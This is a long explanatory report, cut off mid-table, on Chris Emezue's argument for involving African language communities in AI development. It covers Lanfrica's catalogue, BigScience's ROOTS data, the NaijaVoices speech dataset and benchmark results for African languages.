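# Chris Emezue on including African language communities in AI development

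## Who Chris Emezue is and what he argues

Chris Emezue is a Nigerian machine-learning researcher and the founder of Lanfrica, whose online catalogue links to datasets, papers and software for African languages. He works mainly on natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with human language. He argues that AI works poorly for speakers of African languages because they are missing from the data it learns from, and that these speakers should help build that data, govern its use and share in the income from it.

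Emezue came to AI through mathematics. In AIhub's *New voices in AI* (2022), a podcast for early-career researchers, he recalled winning a scholarship to study mathematics in Russia, wanting to do something practical with it, and discovering deep learning in a textbook by François Chollet. By July 2022 he was a master's student at the Technical University of Munich and a visiting researcher at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. Lanfrica dates from his undergraduate years, and AIhub's *Lanfrica* (2022), an interview with the team, lists Bonaventure Dossou and Handel Emezue as members with him. Chris Emezue's website also lists time at the AI company Hugging Face, where he organised a drive to record spoken digits in African languages, and volunteer work on Nigeria's national AI policy. He gave a seminar at the University of Cape Town in November 2025, and the university's write-up, *Making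 African AI Visible* (2025), places his research at the University of Montreal and Mila.

Emezue has done much of his language work through Masakhane, a grassroots research community for African language technology. Its approach is participatory. People who speak a language work on its datasets and models as researchers and co-authors, whereas a conventional project might only collect sentences from them. *MasakhaNER*, a 2021 dataset for training software to pick out names in text, has about sixty authors, including Emezue, who gave a talk on the participatory approach in 2022. Members give different reasons for the work. Wilhelmina Nekoto, a Masakhane researcher whom Lirri reported on for the digital-rights group CIPESA, treats language as part of freedom of speech, while Emezue talks more about who owns the data. Masakhane has since gained an African Languages Hub led by Chenai Chair, whom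 the AI Now Institute interviewed for *Reframing Impact* (2026) before that year's AI summit in India.

A few terms recur throughout this report. A low-resource language has too little usable digital text or speech for engineers to train AI systems well by standard methods. The label depends on the amount of data, not the number of speakers. Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo all count as low-resource, though about 175 million Nigerians speak one of them as their primary language, according to Okafor in *Who Gets Heard by AI?* A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. One way to adapt it is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller, specific dataset. Automatic speech recognition software turns recorded speech into text.

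### The argument in steps

Emezue makes his case in the 2022 interview and in *"Data Farming" in the Global South*, a January 2024 essay that the data-science platform Zindi republished. He starts with how machine learning works. Developers give a model examples of a language rather than its rules, and training fits a function to those examples. Whatever the examples leave out, the function will probably lack too.

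Few of those examples are in African languages. There are about 2,000 such languages, and Emezue estimated in 2022 that many had fewer than 5,000 sentences available, while some are purely oral. The essay more carefully describes a "perceived lack" of large, good datasets. He thinks the continent has plenty of data but little that developers can find and use, because much of it is in scattered repositories or held by people who fear exploitation if they share it.

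This makes AI tools worse, and Emezue writes that ChatGPT's abilities do not carry over fully to African languages or African subject matter. His example of the second problem is that a wedding in Sudan differs from one in the United States, a point he credits to a talk Wafaa Mohammed gave for Lanfrica. A model trained mostly on American accounts may describe a Sudanese wedding incorrectly in fluent Arabic, and better translation would not help. Emezue makes the same complaint about any AI project whose methods are "copy-pasted from the Global North".

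He concludes from this that the communities who provide data should help develop the technology and benefit from it. Lanfrica calls the practice data farming. In the interview he also said he wanted communities to govern their data, so that a large company could not take it freely and then charge them for the product.

Missing data alone does not show that African language communities should participate in AI development. A rich company could commission recordings in fifty languages and train a good model without consulting speakers about anything. Emezue's argument also has to assume either that outsiders will build the wrong thing, as in the wedding example, or that people who supply something valuable deserve a say in it and a share of the proceeds. He believes both. Accuracy scores can be used to test the early steps of his argument, and they give a little evidence about whether outsiders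 get things wrong, but they cannot show what a company owes the people it records.

There is some evidence for the practical premise that local involvement can produce better tools, though a multinational can also lead the field. Lesan, a start-up for Ethiopian languages, paid students to gather, digitise and align texts, and by mid-2023 it was outperforming Google Translate in Amharic and Tigrinya, according to DW's *Bridging the AI language gap in Africa and beyond* (2023). But in *PazaBench* (2026), a November comparison of speech recognition in 39 African languages, Meta's Omnilingual models had the lowest median error rates.

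### Where the 0.1% figure comes from

Emezue writes in the essay that African languages make up about 0.1% of the languages on the internet. Taken literally, this is wrong, because *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) counts 53 African-language editions among 341 active Wikipedias. He presumably means a share of online content.

His source is uncertain. The closest published match is in the DW article, which appeared six months before the essay. DW reported that all African, American and Oceanian languages together made up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, an open archive of billions of web pages. It also reported that the archive supplied about 60% of the training examples for the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. If his number came from DW, it is an upper limit on the share of pages in one archive, and it covers American and Oceanian languages as well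 as African ones. DW also found that Dutch appears almost 700 times as often as Amharic, though each has a little over 20 million first-language speakers.

The share has since grown from a tiny base. A University of Pretoria research associate who publishes as abumafrim reported that 29 detected African languages reached a record 0.057% of pages in the January 2026 crawl, compared with 42% for English. Igbo pages more than doubled in one month, which suggests that part of the change comes from where the crawler happened to go.

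OBDILCI's *Cybergeography of Language Families* (2024), which uses a statistical model of the web instead of counting pages as Common Crawl does, put African languages at 4.25% of web content in April 2024, more than forty times Emezue's number. Even so, these languages had 11.68% of the world's speakers (counting second-language speakers), so their share of content was roughly a third of their share of speakers. Both methods show under-representation but differ greatly on its size. The crawl is the better guide for an argument about AI, since developers train on crawls. Azime and colleagues found that African languages, including Moroccan Arabic and Afrikaans, account for less than 0.5% of FineWeb2, a cleaned multilingual corpus of web pages with over four billion non-English documents.

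### Bigger models and learning from little data

Emezue told AIhub that research pointed away from the idea that more computing power and larger models would solve most of AI's problems, or at least that scale "may not be the only future of AI". Many researchers held that idea in 2022. He named out-of-distribution generalisation, a model's ability to cope with data or situations unlike those in its training, as a main challenge for the next five to ten years.

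Emezue treats learning from little or no data as a special case of the problem of generalisation. A likely reason is that a model that has seen only 5,000 sentences of a language will find nearly everything a speaker says to it new, so it has to generalise far more often than a model trained on billions of English sentences. His other research interest, causality, is related. Ordinary training picks up correlations, whereas causal structure learning tries to recover what causes what, in the hope that those relations still hold when the data changes.

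Tone illustrates this, though Emezue did not use the example. In English, pitch seldom determines which word a speaker said, so a speech recogniser can do well while ignoring it. The linguist Kaosarat Aina explained to Okafor that in Yoruba the same sounds form different words at different pitches. Ignoring pitch therefore causes errors in Yoruba. Emezue offered the link as a research aim, without a result showing that causal methods would fix this.

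He also said in the interview that one "cannot just use" large pre-trained models for such languages, because they need enormous amounts of data. That was too strong. *A Few Thousand Translations Go a Long Way!* (2022), which he co-wrote with a large team, shows that a pre-trained model can be adapted to African news translation with a small dataset, because it builds on what it learned from other languages.

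Later work on speech fits this middle position, because it found that scale helps but has not yet replaced data in the language itself. *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (2026) tested whether models trained on very many languages would transfer to Bambara, spoken in Mali, without any Bambara in their training data, and found that they did not. Models from Meta trained with even a negligible amount of Bambara did remarkably better. The best system overall still had a word error rate of 47.5%. This rate is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. *WaxalNet* (2026) compared models fine-tuned on one African language with models fine-tuned on 19 together. Combining the languages changed the error rate by less than four percentage points in any language, more often raising it than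 lowering it.

Emezue has said less about where AI as a whole is heading. When invited to pose a question to the podcast's next guest, he asked whether the current pace of AI could lead to artificial general intelligence, which he described as super-smart machines doing amazing things, in about twenty years. He called the subject very controversial and told the guest to leave *Terminator* out of it. He gave no forecast of his own and took no position on catastrophic risk. The ethical worry he raised was about data ownership.

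### How well AI handles African languages in 2026

In 2022, Emezue wanted to be able to talk to Google or Siri in his native language, get a reply and "get things done". Research on African languages has grown since then. In *Charting the Landscape of African NLP*, Alabi, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) reviewed 884 papers from five years of this research, and they attribute part of the growth to community-led projects and new funding.

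In *The State of Large Language Models for African Languages*, Hussen, Sewunetie and colleagues (2026) examined twenty language models of various sizes and identified 41 supported African languages, about 2% of the total. Only Amharic, Swahili, Afrikaans and Malagasy were always supported, according to the paper's 2025 version.

Support is also a weak word. A company can list a language when its model produces recognisable sentences in it, and the quality may still be poor. Muhammad, in *The Illusion of Inclusion*, a talk on how language models misrepresent African languages, blames biased training data, inaccurate evaluation and cultural blindness. The gap shows up when researchers give a model the same kinds of task in English and in African languages. Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, in *AfroBench*, built a test collection covering 64 languages, and Azime and colleagues, who work with Masakhane,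 compared models on a smaller version with 14. GPT-4.1 had the best African average:

| Task | English | Average of 14 African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying what a user wants | 87.8 | 84.4 |
| Sorting text by topic | 89.7 | 84.8 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 88.5 | 67.5 |
| Reading comprehension | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| Exam-style knowledge | 71.4 | 60.2 |
| Mathematics | 82.4 | 59.9 |
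| Translation | 73.1 | 47.3 |
| Average | 81.0 | 67.0 |

The difference is small on the two classification tasks at the top. It is larger when the model has to reason or write in the language, as a person asking for help needs it to do. Azime and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, often answered in English or not at all when prompted in Fon, Tigrinya, Oromo or Bambara.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have probably narrowed the gap. IT Brief UK reported a study by the translation company RWS in which Google's Gemini Pro scored above 4.5 out of 5 in Kinyarwanda, where earlier versions had struggled to write coherent text. An older edition of Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page put several Claude models at 78% to 91% of their English score in Swahili and 53% to 80% in Yoruba. Anthropic now reports results for Claude Fable 5.2 and its siblings on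 a different test with 42 languages, so the older percentages should not be treated as current. African languages still lagged more broadly in 2026, however. CLEAR Global's *Lessons from advancing African language AI*, which draws on a project that ended in March, places them behind the languages of India as well as English and Mandarin.

Missing data seems to be the main reason AI models do worse in African languages. Across the 14 languages, Azime and colleagues found that GPT-4o's performance relative to English rose with the amount of text in FineWeb2, with a rank correlation of 0.85 for sorting by topic and 0.64 for translation (1 would be a perfect match). They warn that 14 languages is a small sample. In *PazaBench*, Arabic is an exception. It has more data than most of the languages compared but the highest character error rate, above 0.90 when averaged over all the models, while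 Lingala and Luganda are below 0.35. *PazaBench* attributes this to script, since developers trained most of these systems largely on languages written in the Latin alphabet. More Arabic recordings might do little for a system that handles the script badly.

Speech is nearer to what Emezue asked for, and results vary widely by language. After fine-tuning on a single language, the *WaxalNet* models got about one word in nine wrong in Luganda and about seven in ten in Ikposo, a language of Togo and Ghana, yet both could be listed as supported languages. Even in English, systems with error rates below 5% on standard tests do five to ten times worse on African accents, according to *AfriVox-v2* (2026).

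Products have nonetheless arrived. In November 2025, Okafor wrote that Siri, Alexa and ChatGPT's voice mode did not work meaningfully in Nigerian languages. Whitehead (2026) reports in *AethexAI Adds 25+ African Languages to Voice Agents With Kora 2.0* that a year later AethexAI added more than 25 languages and dialects to its voice agents, including Yoruba, Hausa and Igbo. Pawa's agents hold conversations in several Kenyan languages, and businesses can build their own assistants on them, according to Russo (2026) in *AI gets chatty in Swahili*. Voice AI no longer leaves these languages out. But a voice agent that a company buys for its customers differs from the general assistant Emezue had in mind, and the number of languages it supports does not show how accurate it is. As recently as June, Whitehead (2026) described the trouble such systems were having in South Africa in *South African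 Voice AI Stumbles on Local Accents, Latency and Languages*.

Many Africans mix languages within a sentence, a difficulty that a list of languages doesn't show. In *Intron brings natural African language mixing to voice AI*, Gibson (2026) gives the example of a doctor who may deliver the diagnosis in English and switch to another language to reassure the patient. Intron, a Nigerian-founded company, released its Sahara v2.5 model in August for this kind of speech. *AfriSwitch* (2026) tested that model on mixed speech against Gemini 3.6 and others, and gave every system a label for the dominant language in each recording. Such labels are rarely available for real callers, so the scores are an upper bound on what the same systems would achieve without them.

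## Finding and cataloguing the African language data that exists

Emezue devoted his seminar at the University of Cape Town (UCT) on 5 November 2025 to the claim that part of the apparent data shortage is a failure to find existing work. His example was a machine translation dataset for Ibibio, a language of southern Nigeria. The dataset has 1,820 lines of translated text and has been openly available for years, but it is on Google Sheets, where an ordinary search does not reach it. A Google search for an Ibibio dataset is therefore likely to return the answer that no widely recognised one exists. Work can also go unnoticed within a single institution. According to UCT's account of the seminar, dated 10 November, Jonathan Shock, a professor there, commented that four groups at the university were working on MRI data without knowing about one another.

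Emezue first had trouble finding earlier research when he and Bonaventure Dossou worked on Fon, which about two million people speak in Benin. He told AIhub that Google turned up little because much of the research was buried in GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In *Lanfrica*, their first paper on the project, Emezue and Dossou (2020) describe a "Researcher A" who wants to build a Fon–French translation system. Other people may have built one already, but to compare results, Researcher A would have to interview them, look for their papers and find out which sentences they tested on. Ignoring the earlier systems and publishing a new one is easier, but the next researcher may then have the same trouble finding it.

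Tan and Duan (2026), in *Beyond Catalogue Counts*, tested a version of this claim worldwide. They looked up the 200 most widely spoken languages in two established catalogues, the LRE Map and the Linguistic Data Consortium's. Neither listed any datasets for 118 of the languages, and another 23 had fewer than one per ten million speakers. Tan and Duan then used a language model to search research papers for datasets in those 141 languages, and people checked every candidate. They found 609 datasets in 53 languages. These included 26 for Setswana and 16 for Nigerian Pidgin, which had none in the catalogues, and 19 for Swahili, which had 4.

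So Emezue is right about many languages. But the search found nothing for the other 88, and 253 of the 609 datasets had no working public link or were available only through restricted channels. Tan and Duan initially looked at no more than 400 papers per language, mostly in English, so they probably missed some datasets. Even so, they found no sign of a large amount of overlooked data for most of the languages they searched.

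### How Lanfrica works

Lanfrica collects metadata about resources, such as their language, author, location and licence, rather than their content. The team started with the repositories of organisations that share work in African languages. Its software crawls the records there, identifies the language of each resource and tries to remove false matches. Lanfrica then stores the metadata under that language and links to the original host, where the data stays. Emezue and Dossou chose this arrangement in 2020 to avoid copyright problems, and it also leaves the owner in control of the data.

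Identifying the language is the hard part. In March 2022 Lanfrica listed 2,189 African languages, with variants of their names, and Emezue said that a simple text search produced many false positives. Some language names have other meanings. Wan is a language of Côte d'Ivoire, but "WAN" also stands for wide area network, and Swati is both a language of southern Africa and a common Indian first name.

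Text search also misses some resources. Fon is also called Fongbe, and some datasets carry only its three-letter code. Adjovi, Olufemi and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Text and Speech Resources for Hausa and Fongbe*, searched each site for both names and the code. Other resources never name their languages. Tan and Duan's software overlooked languages when papers used a multilingual dataset but mentioned only some of the languages in it. Emezue, in *New open source tool catalogs African language resources*, an article on Lanfrica's launch, wrote that its algorithms could identify languages that a work does not specify. He said they did so "with much effectiveness" but gave no error rate.

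Anyone can also add a resource. This brings in work that a crawler would never reach, such as a spreadsheet, but it introduces duplicate entries and bad links. When AIhub interviewed him, Emezue was still working on removing duplicates and on tests for broken links. He also wanted to connect each paper to the datasets it introduced or used.

### From the 2020 proposal to the present catalogue

Lanfrica's original plan covered only machine translation and relied more on volunteers. Researchers would fill in a form about their own projects or recommend a colleague for Lanfrica to email. Each entry would include test scores and, where possible, a link to the test data, which is what Researcher A needed. The 2020 paper reported no results because the website was unfinished. Handel Emezue, a software engineer, joined in October 2021 and did the initial work on the site, which the founders paid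 for themselves.

Lanfrica launched officially on 15 February 2022 with entries for 2,199 languages, according to MultiLingual's *Lanfrica launches catalog of African language resources*. Many of those entries had no resources attached. Afrikaans had 28 resources and Swati had eight. Of ten languages in the Gbe group, only Fon had any.

Emezue suggested that such counts could help direct money towards neglected languages. But a zero can mean either that no data exists or that the data is missing from the catalogue. A funder relying on the two older catalogues would have concluded that Setswana had no datasets. A low count is a good reason to search further, but on its own it is weak evidence for funding data collection from scratch.

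Lanfrica later added other kinds of work, including 239 articles from AfricArXiv, an archive for African research. These articles described 161 languages, but 156 of them had between one and four articles each. Somali had the most, with seven. Most articles were about linguistics, including syntax and sound systems. Even one such record is useful for a language like Wan, because it can lead an engineer to a description of the grammar and to a linguist who knows the language. But an article on a language's sound system may contain only a few dozen example sentences, which is too few to train a translation system.

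More recent counts show the same unevenness. Adjovi and colleagues found over 60 resources for Hausa on Lanfrica and 18 for Fon. Apart from sentences paired with translations, they put the available Fon text at about 170,000 words, compared with roughly seven million for Hausa. About 134,000 of the Fon words come from the Jehovah's Witnesses website, whose terms forbid using its text for machine learning, which leaves around 35,000 words.

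Fon has more data for translation and speech because people set out to make it. Dossou and Emezue compiled 117,029 pairs of Fon and French sentences, and published another 25,377 pairs of everyday dialogue that they had crowdsourced. There is also a 61-hour corpus of Fon speech with French translations. A catalogue can help others reuse these datasets once they exist.

Lanfrica has not removed the need to search several sources either. Adjovi and colleagues write that a researcher building a Fon translation system must still search Hugging Face, Zenodo, GitHub and the academic literature separately. They searched six repositories, including Lanfrica, and then built their own portal listing the size, format and licence of each resource for the two languages.

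### Linking compared with hosting

The South African Centre for Digital Language Resources (SADiLaR) takes a different approach, running a repository that stores datasets and software for the country's languages. The repository held 406 items in August 2022. Setaka and Trollip compared it with Lanfrica in *Resource Repositories and linking resources* and concluded that the two complement each other. Both researchers disclose that they work at SADiLaR, so the comparison is not fully independent.

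SADiLaR requires contributors to log in and approves each submission, which slows them down but gives it some control over quality. Lanfrica covers the whole continent and more kinds of material, including research papers and popular media. But it only links to this material, so it depends on other people to keep their files online. If the owner of the Ibibio spreadsheet deleted it, Lanfrica would still have a description of the dataset, but nobody could use the data.

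Hosting a resource does not guarantee access to it either. Setaka and Trollip found that a SADiLaR record for a pronunciation dictionary had no file to download and a contact address that no longer worked. They also note that researchers may not use an online resource, or even know about it. Their comparison contains no usage figures for either service, so it does not show how much research the two have made possible.

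### The BigScience catalogue and BLOOM

BigScience is a fuller test because its participants catalogued data and then trained a large model on what they could obtain. This research collaboration of more than a thousand people began in 2021 with the aim of building an open multilingual language model. Between October and December of that year, it held online hackathons, including one with Masakhane for African languages, where people listed possible sources of text and speech.

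*Documenting Geographically and Contextually Diverse Data Sources* (McMillan-Major, Alyafeai and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting catalogue. Emezue is one of the paper's 18 authors, which confirms his part in the catalogue, though the paper does not name the organisers of each hackathon. Only 41 people submitted entries across all the events. By 14 December 2021 the catalogue had 192 entries, 18 of which had Africa as their main location.

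Counted by language, 29 entries involved the Niger-Congo family, which includes Swahili, Yoruba, Igbo and Zulu. Vietnamese alone had as many. Of the Niger-Congo entries, 13 were organisations that work on these languages or hold material in them, 11 were primary sources, such as newspapers or websites, and five were processed datasets.

The catalogue fed into ROOTS, the 1.6-terabyte collection that BigScience used for training. Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues (2023), in *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus*, list the amount of text in each language. Adding up the 22 languages they class as African, which do not include Arabic, gives about 0.43 gigabytes:

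| Measure | African languages | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue entries involving Niger-Congo languages | 29 | 192 | 15% |
| Human languages in ROOTS | 22 | 46 | 48% |
| Data in ROOTS, including computer code | 0.43 GB | about 1,610 GB | 0.03% |

Twenty-two languages, almost half of the total, supplied about 0.027% of the data. English had over a thousand times as much text as all of them together. Swahili and Yoruba made up three-quarters of the 22 languages' text, and Fon had 2.5 megabytes.

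The shares differ so much mainly because a catalogue counts sources rather than the amount of text in them. A small collection of stories and a national newspaper's archive each count as one entry. BigScience eventually gathered at least 21 sources for each group of languages it considered, but this could not equalize the amount of text across the groups.

BigScience's data processing widened the gap. About 38% of ROOTS came from OSCAR, a ready-made collection of web pages. BigScience used OSCAR only for 13 languages in which native speakers had helped set the quality filters, and these included none of the 22 African languages. From the websites that participants had suggested, the team kept ordinary web pages, discarded formats such as PDF, and dropped any site with less than two megabytes of text left after cleaning. This was a sensible way to save effort in Spanish, which had 108 sites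 in the final collection, but in Fon, a site just under the limit would have held almost as much text as ROOTS had for the whole language.

One of the ROOTS paper's sources is *MasakhaNER*, which Emezue co-wrote, though he is not an author of the ROOTS paper itself. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) lists him among the contributors to the dataset for the finished model, which had 176 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The BLOOM project was unusually open about its data and included many African languages, but community cataloguing had not given those languages a substantial share of the training text.

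### Open models and collections since BLOOM

BLOOM is now mainly of historical interest. Later projects have focused more directly on African languages. Azime and colleagues cite several, including Cheetah, a 2024 model that generates text in 517 African languages. Developers also often adapt an existing model, which takes less new text than BigScience needed for BLOOM.

*AfriqueLLM* (2026) uses this method with a collection of 26 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. ROOTS had perhaps one or two hundred million tokens of African language text, estimated roughly from its size. The two totals aren't directly comparable, because the newer one also includes code, mathematics and text in major languages. Most of the African language text in the newer collection comes from FineWeb2, the cleaned web collection. The developers also machine-translated English documents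 into 17 African languages. Translation can produce more text than any catalogue could uncover, but it carries over the content of the English originals, so it doesn't address the problem Emezue illustrates with his wedding example.

Other projects depend more on finding existing data. *MzansiText and MzansiLM* (2026), which presents an open text collection and model for South African languages, lists SADiLaR's text corpora among its resources. Owusu (2026), in *Africa-Papers*, gathered 844,807 academic papers by African researchers or about Africa, totalling about 10 billion tokens. They came from journals in 31 countries, an agricultural archive and other open sources. This resembles the scattered work Emezue describes, since the papers existed before anyone assembled them for training. However, many are probably in English or French, so they may teach a model more about African farming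 or medicine than about how to discuss those subjects in Fon.

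## NaijaVoices: recording 1,800 hours of speech with Nigerian communities

In 2021, Emezue and Bonaventure Dossou built speech recognition systems for Igbo and Fon. As Dossou and Emezue (2021) explain in *OkwuGbé*, they could find no public Igbo recordings with transcripts, so they licensed about 207 hours of telephone speech from the Linguistic Data Consortium in the United States. People had made the calls in 2014 and 2015 from streets, homes and vehicles, and many of the recordings were noisy. The transcripts also lacked diacritics, the marks on letters that show tone and some vowel sounds. Igbo readers need tone marks to tell whether *akwa* means "cloth", "egg" or "to cry".

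After Dossou and Emezue filtered the collection, 2.5 hours remained. A model trained on those 2.5 hours had a word error rate of 55%, compared with 98% for one trained on the uncleaned recordings. The tests may explain part of the difference, since each model was apparently tested on the same kind of recording it had trained on, and the cleaned test had only 100 clips. For Fon, they had about ten hours of speech, read by 28 people in quiet conditions, and the error rate was 42.5%. They ended by saying they had begun to gather new Igbo speech, this time with the diacritics.

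### Data farming

By January 2024, Emezue had set two conditions for data farming, participation and shared benefit. In his essay on Zindi, he asks only that the benefits reach communities "in one way or another".

*The NaijaVoices Dataset* (Emezue, The NaijaVoices Community and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with data mining, which here means collecting data from people in a way that depletes their communities and gives nothing back. In computing, the term usually means searching data for patterns. Gloria Emezue, Lanfrica's research lead, makes the same contrast in *Ethical Sourcing of African Language Data*, where she describes exploitation as "something of a mindset".

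The comparison with mining is imperfect, because a recording is still there after someone copies it. What a community can lose is its bargaining position, once the recordings are out, and perhaps its willingness to take part again. The two conditions are also loose. They don't say how much influence contributors should have or how large the benefit should be, so a company that hired local reviewers and paid its readers could argue that it met both. Whether a project counts as farming therefore depends on what people actually did in it. (NaijaVoices also requires commercial users to reach an agreement that supports the language communities.)

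### Writing the sentences

Speech datasets usually start with text for people to read aloud. Copying text from the web is easy, but Emezue and colleagues found that most online text in African languages is biblical or translated from Western material. A system trained on recordings of such text learns little about local life, which is the problem in Emezue's wedding example. The team therefore wrote its own sentences, which also avoided the kind of copyright restriction that covers most Fon text on the web.

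The team recruited 144 writers, 48 for each of Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, and a supervisor for each language. The supervisors helped choose 100 themes and gave examples for each. One theme was traditional counting systems, for which writers consulted elders and old sources. Each writer wrote 48 sentences per theme, including questions, commands and narration in different tenses. Two reviewers checked each batch, and the writers had to correct their own errors. The supervisors handled harder cases, such as a new word with no settled translation or a disagreement over diacritics.

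At that rate the writers would have produced 691,200 sentences. The dataset has about 645,000 unique sentences, so about 7% of those written were presumably duplicates or left out.

### Recording them

Earlier African projects faced a trade-off between the quality and quantity of recordings. If people travel to a recording booth and take turns, someone can supervise them closely, but the result is usually only tens of hours. A phone app reaches many people at once, but they have to work out the instructions alone, and many of the recordings are bad.

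NaijaVoices used an app and put a trained facilitator in charge of each session. The team hired facilitators who knew the language well and had a good reputation locally, and trained them in recording, data ethics and informed consent. The facilitators went into their communities, explained the project and how the data would be used, and answered questions. When someone agreed to become a "voice donor", the facilitator guided them through the session and made sure they pronounced the words correctly. Other people reviewed a random sample of each facilitator's recordings. The team reached all of Nigeria's geopolitical zones in three months.

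In Phase 1, about 5,220 people read 240 sentences each, or roughly 15 minutes of speech per person. In Phase 2, about 105 people read at least 6,000 sentences each, to provide the longer recordings of one voice that text-to-speech software needs. They supplied nearly a third of all the hours. Together the two phases produced 1.9 million recordings, or about three readings of each sentence.

| Language | Hours | Speakers | Different sentences |
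|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 605 | 1,879 | 218,000 |
| Igbo | 626 | 1,808 | 215,000 |
| Yoruba | 607 | 1,768 | 212,000 |
| Total | 1,839 | 5,455 | 645,000 |

Emezue and colleagues list eight earlier datasets for these languages, which total under 300 hours. The largest has 120 hours of Bible readings by a single speaker. The list omits the telephone collection that Emezue had licensed in 2021, but NaijaVoices is still several times larger than the total with that collection added.

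The dataset's quality is harder to judge. About 65% of the clips got the highest score on an automatic test for background noise, but that score can also mean that a clip is largely silence. The sentences take three or four seconds on average, but the shortest clip lasts 0.06 seconds and the longest Hausa clip lasts 22 minutes, so a few faulty files evidently remain.

### Children, older speakers and consent

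The speakers are 58% female and mostly young. People aged 18 to 29 make up 65.9%, children aged 6 to 17 make up 25.7%, and people aged 30 or over make up only 8.4%. Emezue and colleagues call this diverse, but even in Nigeria's young population, the share of people over 30 is far higher. The writers asked elders about counting systems, but the recordings include few older speakers, so a system trained on them may do worse for that group. The paper does not break down error rates by age, so readers cannot check this.

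The figures also imply about 1,400 children. Their recordings are useful for building reading tutors and school assistants that can recognise children's speech. But a six-year-old cannot judge what it means to let companies train products on a recording, so a parent or guardian has to consent. Emezue and colleagues write that facilitators learned about informed consent, but they describe no separate procedure for children. They also don't say whether any children took part in Phase 2, where several hours of one voice could help someone build a synthetic copy of it. The team published only an ID number, age range and gender for each speaker, but people who know a speaker may still recognise the voice.

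*AfriVoices-KE* (Wanzare, Amol and colleagues, 2026) describes a Kenyan project that made different choices from NaijaVoices and collected about 3,000 hours of speech from 4,777 people in five languages. The team wanted each of five age groups, from 18 up to 60 and over, to provide at least 15% of the contributions, but they recruited too few people over 50. Like NaijaVoices, they relied on trusted local people to find speakers. This evidently did not remove every reason for distrust, since many participants did not want to give ID and phone numbers, and some doubted the project's intentions.

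### What the experiments measured

Emezue and colleagues fine-tuned existing speech recognition models on NaijaVoices and compared word error rates before and after. The word error rate is the number of words substituted, left out or added, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. If the correct transcript is "the market opens early on Friday" and a model outputs "the market open early Friday today", it has substituted "open" for "opens", left out "on" and added "today", which is three errors in six words, or 50%. The rate can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors, so an output of twenty words, all wrong, would have a rate of 333%.

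The NaijaVoices paper reports that fine-tuning reduced word error rates by an average of 75.86% for OpenAI's Whisper, 52.06% for Meta's MMS and 42.33% for XLSR, another Meta model. All three were failing before fine-tuning. The 75.86% reduction is for the small Whisper model, whose average error rate fell from 225.47% to 54.43%, still more than one error for every two words. XLSR and the 300-million-parameter MMS model started at exactly 100%. Both had learned from audio alone and could not yet turn speech into text, so fine-tuning on almost any transcribed speech would have improved them.

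The table compares the smaller model, fine-tuned separately for each language, with a harder competitor, the one-billion-parameter MMS model, which Meta had already trained to transcribe over a thousand languages. The NaijaVoices team lacked the computing power to fine-tune MMS. FLEURS is an outside test of read sentences in 102 languages.

| Word error rate (%) | MMS 300M, fine-tuned on NaijaVoices | MMS 1B, not fine-tuned on it |
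|---|---|---|
| NaijaVoices test: Igbo | 40.3 | 68.2 |
| NaijaVoices test: Yoruba | 51.7 | 73.1 |
| NaijaVoices test: Hausa | 43.8 | 48.8 |
| **NaijaVoices test: average** | **45.2** | **63.4** |
| FLEURS: Igbo | 47.3 | 44.6 |
| FLEURS: Yoruba | 57.0 | 53.6 |
| FLEURS: Hausa | 47.6 | 25.5 |
| **FLEURS: average** | **50.6** | **41.2** |

The smaller model does better on the project's own test and worse on the outside one. The project's test favours models trained on NaijaVoices. It includes 20 speakers who are absent from the training data, but the team drew the rest of the test at random from the whole dataset. People read each sentence about three times in total, so some test sentences probably also appear in the training data, read by someone else.

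FLEURS is also flawed. Ogun (2026) notes in *Sometin Beta Pass Notin* that many of its Yoruba transcripts lack diacritics, so a system can lose points for writing them correctly. That might account for the small gap in Yoruba but not for the large one in Hausa. After fine-tuning, the small Whisper model had an error rate of 21% on the project's Hausa test but 39% on FLEURS, much higher than the larger MMS model's. Training on NaijaVoices clearly enabled small models to transcribe these languages, but in 2025 it had not made them better than a larger existing model on unfamiliar recordings.

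### Was it the data or the participation?

These results also don't show how much of the benefit came from having 1,800 hours of speech and how much came from collecting it with communities. To find out, Emezue and colleagues would have needed to train the same model on NaijaVoices and on a dataset of similar size gathered without community involvement, which they didn't have. They compared samples of Hausa and Yoruba clips with clips from Common Voice, Mozilla's volunteer recording project, and found that the NaijaVoices clips covered a wider range of sounds. But Common Voice had only 170 speakers in those languages, so a project with thousands would probably cover a wider range however it recruited them.

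A smaller comparison is now possible. For *NaijaS2ST*, Maltais, Jeon and colleagues (2026) collected between 55 and 62 hours of training speech in each of the same three languages. The speakers read existing sentences, largely from the news. Coordinators recruited these speakers mostly from their own universities, friends and families, and each speaker received $15 for 250 recordings. Someone could train one model on this speech and another on an equal amount of NaijaVoices, then test both on everyday conversation. The test would be imperfect, since Nigerians ran both projects, but it would show whether sentences written by the community improve accuracy.

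In *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages*, DeRenzi, Dixon and colleagues (2025) cite the NaijaVoices team's estimate that the dataset's true cost was more than US$600,000, or over $325 an hour. They put the usual cost of recording African speech at more than $100 to $150 an hour in the best case. The two estimates may not cover the same work, but if the participatory method does cost two or three times as much, a funder could buy far more ordinary recordings for the same money. Whether that would be better depends on how much the extra hours help.

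### How much speech is enough?

The first hours help most. Akera, Nafula and colleagues (2025), in *How much speech data is necessary for ASR in African languages?*, fine-tuned a large Whisper model on increasing amounts of Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda:

| Hours of training speech | Word error rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 44.4 |
| 1 | 47.6 |
| 50 | 12.5 |
| 200 | 9.8 |
| 500 | 8.2 |
| 1,000 | 7.7 |
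| about 1,400 | 7.1 |

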